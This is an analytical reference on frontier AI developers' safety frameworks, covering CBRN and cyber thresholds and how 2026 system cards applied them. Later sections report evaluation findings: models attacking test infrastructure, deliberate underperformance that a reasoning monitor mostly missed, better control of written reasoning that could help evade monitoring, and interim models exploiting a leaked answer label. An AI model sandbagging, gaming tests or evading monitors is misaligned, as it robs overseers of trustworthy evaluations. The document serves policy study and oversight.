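OpenAI has three tiers for CBRN weapons. A model reaches the second when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. The fixed year matters because each new model might seem to add very little if OpenAI compared it with everything on the market, including the previous year's AI models. A model reaches the third tier when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human help.

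OpenAI adds examples, such as the kind of detailed information a person would get from talking to an expert. Evaluators could investigate this with an uplift study whose comparison group has only the older tools, but the tier's definition doesn't require one or specify how large a difference would be "meaningful".

Google DeepMind's threshold is further from anything a tester can observe. A model reaches "CBRN uplift level 1" if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. To apply this threshold, someone has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many would succeed with and without the model, and how many people they would hurt. Experts who agree on every test result could still disagree about the expected harm.

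Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework adds an earlier warning level for CBRN weapons, called a Tracked Capability Level, for models that could lead to "significant but not severe harm". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the earlier level but points out that Google does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. Since the two CBRN levels are otherwise defined in much the same way, which one a model has reached depends on that boundary.

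Meta also starts from outcomes, such as the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skills. It works out scenarios that could lead to each outcome and lists some of the abilities a model would need, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry. A model is "high" risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any of these scenarios. Where possible, Meta compares test results with the performance of experts in the field, but it sets no score for biology at which a model becomes high risk.

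Anthropic has used similar language in its voluntary policy, including in the threshold it called "CBRN-3" in May 2025, which covered significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. By the time it released its Mythos Preview model in 2026, it also had a threshold for novel weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on that model's system card, a model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons whose damage could far exceed that of COVID-19. This wording specifies the attacker and the scale of the disaster fairly well, but not the amount of help.

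### Cyber thresholds

OpenAI's cyber tiers are more concrete than its biological ones. In the second tier, a model gives "substantial capability uplift" to small organisations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In the third, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention or, given only a general goal, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. An evaluator can check whether an exploit works, but it's less clear how many systems count as "many" and what makes one "hardened".

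OpenAI calls these tiers "measurable thresholds". They probably meet the lenient reading of "measurable" in the Code, but they would not meet the strict one, because the public document specifies neither a test nor a result.

Google DeepMind defines its one cyber level as "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". This definition has the same weakness as its biological threshold.

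Meta's framework contains a procedure that an outsider could largely follow:

1. Meta gives the model simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which it has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The model gets ten attempts at each.
2. If the success rate is below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates the model "moderate or lower" for its first two cyber outcomes and doesn't have to test it further for them.
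3. If the rate is 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model "high" and holds the deployment until it has finished harder tests.
4. The model keeps the "high" rating if it succeeds reliably at realistic attacks. One example is breaking through a simulated company network from start to finish without setting off the standard alarms. Another is producing working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

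The 75% figure is stricter than it may look because a model needs only one success in ten attempts. If all the challenges were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that succeeded on 13% of attempts would reach 75%. The tests in step 4 have no percentage but are still quite definite, since people can usually agree on whether an alarm went off.

The procedure has some gaps. Meta introduces the 75% figure and both of the harder tests with "for example", although it later treats 75% as the threshold. It also doesn't fix the set of challenges, so it could choose an easier or harder set after seeing how a model performs. In one sentence, Meta writes that models scoring "below" the threshold go on to the harder tests, which is clearly a drafting mistake. Meta has not yet set thresholds for a third cyber outcome, large-scale fraud.

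xAI had no cyber threshold in December 2025. It relied on training its models to refuse criminal requests, because outside testers had found them less capable than a human professional at realistic hacking tasks. By June 2026 it was writing that frontier models could already give "meaningful uplift" to people planning and carrying out cyberattacks. In a framework with tiers, such a finding might put a model into a higher tier and trigger safeguards listed in advance. xAI's new text describes refusal training, filters and monitoring, but no level of ability at which it would have to do more.

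### The numbers that OpenAI and Google keep to themselves

OpenAI sets some numbers in advance. Before it deploys a model, it runs automated evaluations and compares the results with performance levels it has "pre-determined" to indicate that the model may have reached a new tier. It doesn't publish these levels in the framework or explain when it sets them.

OpenAI uses these tests mainly to rule out a tier. A result below the level can help show that the model has not reached the tier. Because a result above the level doesn't prove that the model has reached it, OpenAI then looks at other evidence, such as testing by human experts, and makes a "holistic judgment". It has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule this out. This works as a safety margin, though OpenAI doesn't say how much doubt is enough.

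OpenAI's document mentions California's law and the EU Code but not New York's RAISE Act. Once that Act's duty to describe thresholds "in detail" takes effect, New York officials will have reason to ask OpenAI for the threshold levels it has not published.

Google DeepMind designs "alert thresholds" to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. They can draw on test scores, expert opinion and other information, and Google does not publish them in its framework. When a model reaches one, Google examines the model more closely and draws up a response plan. If Google concludes that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level, the plan "may include updating the alert threshold".

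Google has therefore written down in advance that it may move the alert threshold after a result. There's a reasonable case for this, since an early warning that keeps going off for harmless models is of little use, and the dangerous level itself doesn't change. But that level depends on an estimate of expected harm, so the alert threshold is probably the most definite part of the system. An outsider can't tell where that threshold was before the result or where Google moved it afterwards.

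### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

When a model becomes dangerous, all four developers discussed above add safeguards and then decide whether the remaining risk is low enough, rather than simply stopping.

Google DeepMind has the clearest rule for models that reach no threshold. It deems their risk acceptable. For a model that reaches one of its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. An internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before external deployment. Google also recommends a security standard to protect the model from theft, but may accept weaker security that it considers adequate.

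When Google judges the remaining risk, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. The AI Office would reserve such marginal-risk clauses for exceptional circumstances, but Google's framework doesn't limit its clause this way. Under the clause, the safeguards that a model at a given level will need depend partly on what competitors do, so nobody can know them in advance.

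OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless further safeguards reduce it enough. The public summary of its framework doesn't specify which safeguards apply at each tier. The Code requires a high-level description of the safeguards needed at each tier, so the version for the AI Office should contain one. The Code also makes tiers compulsory for four risks, including harmful manipulation, so that version should contain a tier for manipulation too. In the public summary, OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and sets out no tier.

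Meta sets a more definite target. It deploys a "high" model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", meaning that the model could not substantially contribute to any of the scenarios. Applying this test still requires judgement, but it is clear what Meta must show. Meta is less consistent about "critical" models, which could contribute to a catastrophe during development or create dangers that Meta cannot contain after release. In one place it allows development to continue if the risks are "within acceptable levels", and in another only if safeguards reduce them to "moderate or lower".

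Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the three levels in Meta's earlier framework as "release" for moderate risk, "do not release" for high risk and "stop development" for critical risk. Version 2 replaces these labels with "deploy", "deploy with mitigations" and "develop with mitigations", which gives Meta more room to continue work on a model at the critical level. It also makes that level easier to reach. A model was previously critical only if it could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, but it can now also be critical if continued development could "substantially contribute" to one.

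### xAI's two numerical limits

xAI's first two frameworks offer a test of whether a number makes a criterion better. Its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment" were:

- the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" questions on biology and chemistry, from an internal test that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio;
- the model gives dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

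These limits do well on the first two of the five questions set out at the start of this reference, because xAI named what it would observe and which result would change the verdict. The consequence is also clear, at least on its face: a system that missed either limit would not meet the conditions for deployment. Both limits became public in August 2025, before the tests of any later model, including the one in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which refers to the framework.

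But neither limit measures a dangerous ability. The first measures how often the system refuses, which is a safeguard. A model that knows almost no biology would fail if it answered 10% of the questions, even badly, and an extremely capable model would pass if it answered 4% of them well. xAI's December framework lists tests of ability, including the Virology Capabilities Test and the hacking test Cybench, but sets no score limit for any of them.

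Even as a measure of safeguards, 1 in 20 may be too lax. If a system answers 4% of restricted questions and each attempt is independent, a user who rephrases the same question 20 times has about a 56% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter may block a topic every time or always miss it, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. xAI didn't specify whether the questions included attempts to trick the system, which would make a large difference.

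The MASK limit has a different problem, which is that a model could lie nearly half the time under pressure and still pass. xAI used the test as its criterion for loss of control, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post about the August version, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful aims of its own. The post also calls both thresholds "near-meaningless", because meeting them is little evidence of safety. Dishonesty has some relevance to loss of control, since people find it harder to supervise a system that lies to them. But a model that lied 40% of the time under pressure would hardly be reassuring, and xAI never explained why it chose half.

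xAI had also left itself a way around its limits. Under the December framework, the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark had revealed. The example it gave was a model with dangerous cyber abilities that it released to trusted parties for defence.

In both frameworks xAI said that it planned to add thresholds, but in June 2026 it removed the two it had. The new text requires xAI to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria" without stating them. It also mentions "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" but doesn't set out any. The sentence containing that phrase and the one before it match OpenAI's framework from the previous month word for word. OpenAI does have such tiers, so copying may explain why xAI refers to tiers that its own document lacks.

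The June framework does not mention the old limits or explain why xAI dropped them. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification for a material change, though not necessarily in the framework itself. The limits were poor, and removing them probably did little harm to safety. Anyone can see the removal by comparing the December and June texts, but a comparison of texts would not reveal an unannounced change in how a developer interprets "meaningful" or "severe".

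### How the developers may change their thresholds

OpenAI has the most detailed procedure for changes. It lists the officers and groups that may propose a change, and it presents material changes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish company. It publishes the changes and its reasons in a changelog within 30 days, the maximum SB 53 allows, so it has not promised to publish a new threshold before using it. The unpublished performance levels are not in the framework, so OpenAI could presumably revise them without a changelog entry.

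Google DeepMind and Meta each review their frameworks at least once a year. xAI reviews its framework "periodically".

| Developer | Document | Law it serves | Most precise criterion | Consequence | Rule for changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025 | SB 53 and other requirements | Tiers of capability; the announcement does not give their wording | Mitigations, which the announcement does not match to tiers | SB 53 requires publication and reasons within 30 days |
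| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | SB 53 and the EU Code | Ability to exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-defended critical systems without human help | No deployment unless the remaining risk is acceptable | Board-level oversight; changelog with reasons within 30 days |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 | No separate compliance document; uses the Code's terms | Uplift that causes "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Safeguards, a safety case and internal approval | Yearly review; alert thresholds may change after a model reaches them |
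| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | No separate compliance document; contents fit SB 53 | 75% success within ten attempts on simple hacking challenges | Provisional "high" rating; no deployment until harder tests are complete | Yearly review |
| xAI | Frontier AI Framework, 30 December 2025 | SB 53 | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Condition for deployment | Updates as circumstances change |
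| xAI | Frontier AI Framework, 30 June 2026 | Refers to the EU Code | None | Proceeds only if xAI finds the risk acceptable | "Periodic" review |

### Why some developers keep two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary policy alongside their compliance document. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Both companies say in similar terms that the compliance document covers what the law requires and the voluntary policy contains what the company considers good practice, which may go further.

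OpenAI also gives practical reasons. The laws apply to models above certain training compute thresholds, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on those thresholds. The framework may also define catastrophic risk differently from the laws, and OpenAI wants to be free to develop it as the science advances.

There may also be a legal reason, although neither company gives one. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic noted that developers would be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". If a company puts an ambitious or experimental promise in a separate voluntary policy, the duty to comply probably doesn't apply to that promise, though a misleading public statement about the policy could still create legal problems.

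In a post on Google's framework, the GovAI team member considers separate documents unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep just one. A single document makes it easier to hold a company to its word, because the law then requires the company to keep its best-known promises. But SB 53's incentive to be vague then applies to every promise.

The two documents can share a threshold. OpenAI's second CBRN tier uses the phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which METR quotes from the "High" threshold for biology in the Preparedness Framework. But the compliance document numbers its tiers instead of using names such as "High", so readers have to work out which ones correspond. Anthropic describes much of its compliance framework as an evolution of existing practice, but allows for the Responsible Scaling Policy to differ from what regulations require. Neither company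 commits to keeping the thresholds in its two documents the same.

In February 2026, two months after publishing its compliance framework, Anthropic used the freedom that the split gave it to issue version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy With Risk Reports* describes three additions: regular Risk Reports, review by outside experts, and a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. According to the GovAI post, the outside review applies only under certain conditions.

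The new version also changed what Anthropic would do if its safeguards fell short. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development in that case and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. As the title suggests, Semafor presents the change as a way to avoid falling behind. This is a serious reason, because a company that stops alone may give the lead to a less careful one. But what Anthropic does after a bad result now depends partly on how far ahead it is, which it can judge only at the time.

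When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as models became more capable or competition intensified. That protection covers the compliance framework, but the pledge to pause was in the voluntary policy. Anthropic published the new version of that policy, so it did not make the change quietly, but SB 53's rules for changing a framework probably did not apply.

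### The case against fixed scores

Meta makes the fullest argument for defining thresholds by outcomes. It reasons that the disasters it wants to prevent will stay much the same while models' abilities and the tests for them keep changing, so a framework built on particular scores would soon be out of date. For the same reason, Meta does not commit to a fixed set of tests, and chooses them according to what a model can do and what the latest research recommends. Google DeepMind, like Microsoft, says the science is immature, and it expects its assessments often to involve some subjective analysis.

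Models may also recognise when someone is testing them. xAI warned in December 2025 that a model may then change its behaviour, intentionally or not. A developer can train a model, deliberately or by accident, to do well or badly on a particular test. Meta tries to prevent this by keeping some of its tests from the teams that train the models.

These are good reasons not to let a single score decide whether a model is safe, but weaker reasons not to publish a score at all. Meta combines outcomes with a number. The outcome, a cyberattack that causes mass casualties or large financial losses, stays the same from one version to the next. Meta uses the 75% figure to decide when to examine a model more closely, and can replace it when the test becomes too easy. If the figure is too low, the result is some extra testing and a short delay, which does much less harm than releasing a dangerous model.

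OpenAI's practice supports the same reply, because the company already fixes levels of performance before deployment and so evidently finds them useful despite the immature science. But it hasn't published them. An attacker would learn very little about how to build a weapon from a percentage alone, and SB 53 lets a developer redact anything that would endanger public safety. OpenAI may worry that readers would take a result above the level as proof of danger, when it means only that more testing is needed. It could deal with that by explaining what the level is for, as Meta does.

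The reply is least convincing for models that hide their abilities. Both Meta and OpenAI use low scores to rule out danger, and a model that deliberately underperformed could pass. But leaving the threshold unstated doesn't help, because an expert making an overall judgement relies largely on the same tests.

Numerical thresholds for safeguards raise the same issue of what to publish. Meta gives two figures for BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses requests that could help someone develop biological weapons. The model must respond safely at least 80% of the time in ordinary use and 40% of the time under a typical set of attempts to trick it. The second figure looks alarmingly low, since it would allow unsafe answers to 60% of the questions under attack. It is also ambiguous, because the 40% could apply to each kind of attack separately or to the share of questions on which the model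 withstands all of them. Neither figure can be compared directly with xAI's apparently much stricter limit of 1 in 20, because the two companies used different questions and xAI did not specify any attacks.

Because Meta published the figures, critics can ask why 40% is enough. They could not ask this of a developer whose only published standard is that the remaining risk must be acceptable. Meta has also committed to describing the results in its reports, including which attacks it used and why it chose them. It says it may raise the threshold for more capable models or riskier releases.

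## Whether release reports applied criteria stated beforehand

When Anthropic and OpenAI release a model, they publish a system card describing its tests and safeguards. In their 2026 releases, most of the thresholds were set before the results were known, but they were general, so the companies had to judge whether a model had reached them. OpenAI used exact scores as thresholds in its biology tests, but it first published at least three of them together with the results. Its most serious verdict was that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI applied wording that was already public to reach this verdict, which delayed the release.

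### How to follow a criterion to a verdict

A reader can check a release in four steps:

1. Find the version of the framework that was in force before the release, and note its date.
2. Copy the criterion word for word, because a later summary may differ from it.
3. Find the result to which the developer applied the criterion, in the system card or in a published summary of the Model Report.
4. Ask which result would have produced the opposite verdict.

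If the fourth question has a definite answer that was on record before the tests, the developer applied a criterion fixed earlier. Sometimes a general threshold predates the tests, but nobody could have said beforehand which result would reach it, so the developer applied it by judgement. In other cases, a new or reinterpreted criterion first appears alongside the results, and readers cannot rule out that the results influenced it.

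Older system cards help establish when a developer set a criterion. If the developer used a score as a threshold in the card for its previous model, that threshold was set in advance for the next model, even if it appears in no framework.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

OpenAI assessed Astra under its voluntary Preparedness Framework, in which Critical is the level above High. The Preparedness Framework's conditions for the Critical cyber level match those for the third cyber tier in OpenAI's compliance framework. To meet them, a model must either exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal.

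OpenAI published these conditions in the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, more than a year before it first applied them to Astra. It repeated them, unchanged in substance, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September and in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. The company therefore did not relax the criterion as more evidence came in.

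On 6 August, after a few days of strong results and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September it had run more tests and believed that Astra met the threshold.

One of those tests was ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each step towards taking control of the program, and full credit if it runs code of its own choosing. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. But the company suspected that Astra remembered some of the flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from the following year, and exploited that one instead.

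OpenAI then built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws while doing so. OpenAI says that in separate expert-led tests, Astra took over a computer through a hardened browser when the browser opened a file, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

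The criterion can produce different verdicts, since OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High under the same framework. The line between High and Critical is much harder to locate. The published evidence describes successful attacks on a browser engine, a browser and an operating system, and a careful evaluator could have argued that these are not "many" critical systems or that they do not cover "all severity levels". OpenAI applied a general threshold by judgement and gives no ExploitBench score at which a model becomes Critical.

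That judgement went against OpenAI's commercial interest, since the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. One case does not show how OpenAI would decide a less clear-cut one, but it is evidence that companies do not always use their discretion to clear a model. The ExploitBench result also supports leaving some room for judgement, because if OpenAI's only criterion had been a score on that test fixed in advance, the verdict would have depended partly on what Astra had memorised.

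### The decision to release Astra

After the verdict on Astra's cyber capabilities, OpenAI still had to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Its test was whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI reports two improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of requests meant to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the hardest tasks from a hacking test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs when it should have been solving the task, while Astra never did.

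Neither figure comes with a pass mark, so readers can't tell from the published criterion whether OpenAI would have held the release if Astra had refused 80% of the requests, or if it had attacked the infrastructure in 2% of runs. A comparison with the previous model shows progress, but the previous model was less capable, and a more dangerous model may need much better safeguards to be equally safe.

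Some of the evidence was also unfavourable. One of OpenAI's safeguards monitors the model's written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in that reasoning. In separate tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples, against 48% for its predecessor. The institute concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it does so. OpenAI disclosed these findings and took the trend seriously, but it had not said beforehand how far monitoring could deteriorate before it would stop a release.

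### Astra's biology scores

OpenAI's biology tests come much closer to criteria that an outsider can check. For each test, the company gives an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests but does not prove that a model has reached a given level. The table shows the results. For the High level, the adjusted score counts every refusal as correct, so that a model that refuses often does not look less capable than it is. For the Critical level, the alternative score comes from a "helpful-only" version of the model, which OpenAI has not trained to refuse.

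| Test | Level | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Adjusted or helpful-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | High | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | High | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | High | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Predicting how well a virus shell packages its DNA | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 | Not given separately |
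| Predicting the function of protein variants | Critical, new | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Predicting coronavirus cell entry | Critical, new | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Predicting how a bacterial virus evolves | Critical, new | 9.40 (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 |
| Predicting protein binding | Critical, retired | 30% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Designing DNA sequences | Critical, retired | 90% | 11.3% | Not given separately |

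The thresholds for the High level are based on human performance. In three of the four tests, the threshold is about the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For the virology test, for instance, the test's developer recruited 36 virologists. The one at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to a threshold of 31%. The threshold for the tacit knowledge test is based on the experts' most common answer to each question, which is correct 80% of the time.

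Astra was above the threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI had settled at least part of this method before it assessed Astra. It used the same adjustment for refusals in previous system cards, and it notes that earlier models had also passed the tacit knowledge threshold after the adjustment.

OpenAI doesn't say how many of the four tests a model must pass to count as High. If a model had to pass all four, Astra would not have been High. The result also depends on the adjustment for refusals, without which Astra would have passed only two. Under this adjustment, a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI noticed something like this with Astra, whose adjusted scores rose sharply on some tests, and attributed most of the rise to safety training. The adjustment helps ensure that refusals don't hide an ability, but a high adjusted score is weak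 evidence that the ability exists.

Three of the four current tests for the Critical level, along with their thresholds, first appeared in this card. OpenAI chose them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and described the choice as difficult. When a threshold is first published beside a score below it, readers cannot tell whether the threshold or the score came first.

This is less concerning because OpenAI says it was already working on the replacement tests before it began testing Astra, and because the old and new criteria lead to the same result. OpenAI ran the two retired tests one last time, and Astra was far below their older thresholds. OpenAI also had a good reason to retire the protein-binding test. It had discovered that some interim versions of the model could infer from a label left in the test environment how many correct answers each question had.

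Among the current tests, scores came closest to the threshold on the virus-packaging test. Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, so a threshold of 0.5 would have put both models above it instead of below. On the three new tests, OpenAI would have had to set much lower thresholds to change the outcome.

Outside evidence is harder to fit into this scheme. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra before its release and found that it was among the first models it had tested to design usable proteins within the limits of the task. On a test of evading the screening that companies apply to DNA orders, Astra gave the first answer to earn full marks on both criteria, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the method would work well in practice. Astra also had the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two versions of a virology test. When asked to reproduce biological AI models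 from published papers, a helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, against 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models scored about the same on a test about human pathogens, and Astra did worse on one other test. OpenAI published no Critical threshold for any of these results, so a reader can't tell how high they would have had to be to change that verdict.

The new thresholds are more useful for the next model than for Astra. They have been public since 3 September, so OpenAI has set them in advance for any model it tests later. But it expects to change both the methods and the thresholds as it learns more, and a later card would need to explain any changes.

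### Precautionary designation

In August OpenAI acted as though Astra might be Critical, without claiming that it was. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. This is precautionary designation, in which a developer treats a threshold as reached because it cannot rule out that it has been. Anthropic had done the same a year earlier. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the level of help with weapons that called for its "ASL-3" safeguards, so it released the model with them.

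A ruling that a model has not reached a threshold is a much stronger claim than a precautionary designation, which requires only that the model might have reached it. To rule a threshold out, a developer needs evidence that the model lacks the ability, and tests are poor at showing this. A low score can mean that the model is incapable, that the testers prompted it badly, or that the model refused to answer. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

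A model could also underperform on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so these results do not show that it underperformed on its own initiative in the biology tests. However, they make a low score a less reliable reason to conclude that a model has not reached a threshold.

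The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. A developer that treats a harmless model as dangerous spends money on unnecessary safeguards and annoys legitimate users, while one that wrongly rules out a dangerous ability may release the model without protections it needs.

Neither company has published how much doubt triggers the precaution. Suppose a developer's experts think there is a 20% chance that a model has reached a level. A developer that applies the safeguards unless the chance is below 10% would treat the level as reached, but one that applies them only above 25% would not. Both could describe their practice as precautionary. A stated figure would let a reader check whether a developer was equally cautious about levels whose safeguards are easy to apply and levels whose safeguards would delay a release.

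A precautionary designation can later be confirmed or withdrawn. Astra's cyber designation became a firm finding within four weeks. Its High designation in biology could still be withdrawn, because OpenAI says that laboratory studies comparing people with and without the model's help may change its conclusion.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and the weapons thresholds

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, which concerns known weapons, and CB-2, which concerns new ones. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and applies the same expanded biological safeguards as for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The card covers both the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework.

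Anthropic based its CB-2 verdict on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had already judged to be below CB-2. It found that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that earlier assessment. The company argues that these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts.

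Mythos 5.1 came out only three weeks before Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, presents it as Anthropic's most capable model, with fewer restrictions than its twin, Fable 5.1. So by the time Opus 5.5 came out, Anthropic had already decided which weaknesses kept a model below CB-2. This partly answers the fourth question, since a model that overcame all those weaknesses would presumably have needed a different verdict. But Opus 5.5 failed to improve on "several" of them, which leaves open whether it improved on the rest, and Anthropic does not state in its summary how many a model would have to overcome.

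Anthropic usually assesses models that are not its most capable by comparing them with another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from 28 May, concludes that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from 24 July, makes a similar comparison with Fable 5. The method is reasonable, and the EU Code allows something like it for "similarly safe" models, but it depends on the reference model having been assessed correctly. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it was probably wrong about Opus 5.5 for the same reason. A series of modest improvements could also add up to a large one unnoticed unless the company fully tests a frontier model from time to time.

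### How CB-2 changed in 2026

Under the threshold that applied to Mythos Preview earlier in the year, it was enough for a model to give significant help to certain threat actors. According to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*, version 3.3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the threshold to models that can "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", meaning the expertise of world-leading specialists.

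thezvi objects that this is a strictly harder threshold to reach. A model might speed up a capable team's work a great deal without being able to replace a leading virologist, and under the new wording it would stay below CB-2. The change also assumes that a shortage of top experts is the only obstacle that matters. He adds that the policy itself calls the change a revision, while the Opus 4.8 system card calls it a clarification.

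Anthropic could defend the change itself, because evaluators can probably agree more easily on whether a model does a specialist's job than on whether its help is "significant". But "clarification" is the wrong word for a change that moves some models across the threshold. A clarification would leave every earlier verdict as it was, and readers now have reason to ask whether those verdicts would still hold. The label may also matter legally, because if Anthropic made the same change in its compliance framework, SB 53 would probably require it to publish a justification within 30 days.

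The revision probably made no difference for Opus 4.8. Its reference model at the time was presumably Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already placed below CB-2 under the older wording, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card's chapter on these evaluations. The change matters more for stronger models that came later, since they are more likely to help significantly without replacing a specialist.

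Anthropic had published the newer criterion before it reported Opus 5.5's results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, lists updated thresholds for both novel weapons and the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous report. However, Anthropic introduced the new wording while testing a series of closely related models, so it already had a good idea of how the next one would perform.

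### A twofold acceleration of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research and development looks like the most exact of the three because it contains a number. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reports that it has not measured a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its model development. It adds that the model is far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers.

The difficulty lies in measuring the pace. *Section 2* reports that with Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a productivity gain of about four times and still ruled that the model was below the threshold, on the ground that faster work by individuals does not produce equally fast progress. This is a fair point, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose AI makes a share *f* of research work four times faster and leaves the rest, such as waiting for experiments to run, as it was. The overall speed-up is then

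1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/4).

If *f* is one half, research as a whole goes 1.6 times faster. If *f* is two thirds, it goes exactly twice as fast, and if it is 80%, 2.5 times. The same fourfold gain in productivity can therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on an estimate of *f* that two honest researchers could easily disagree about. (Anthropic may use a quite different method, and this model ignores many things, including any change in the quality of the work.)

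The wording around the number leaves more room for judgment, because somebody must decide how long an acceleration has to last to be "sustained" and how much of it is "AI-attributable". For Mythos Preview, Anthropic attributed the gains it was confident about to human research, and some early claims of large contributions from AI did not hold up when it investigated them. Another weakness was that the measurement reflected the models staff had been using, not the new one.

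This measurement concerns the company's own speed of work, so outsiders can't repeat it as they could a benchmark. Anthropic describes external testing as consistent with its verdict. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 over 10 business days. It asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Answers to these questions would help with the backward-looking problem. METR relied partly on five tasks, including a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly.

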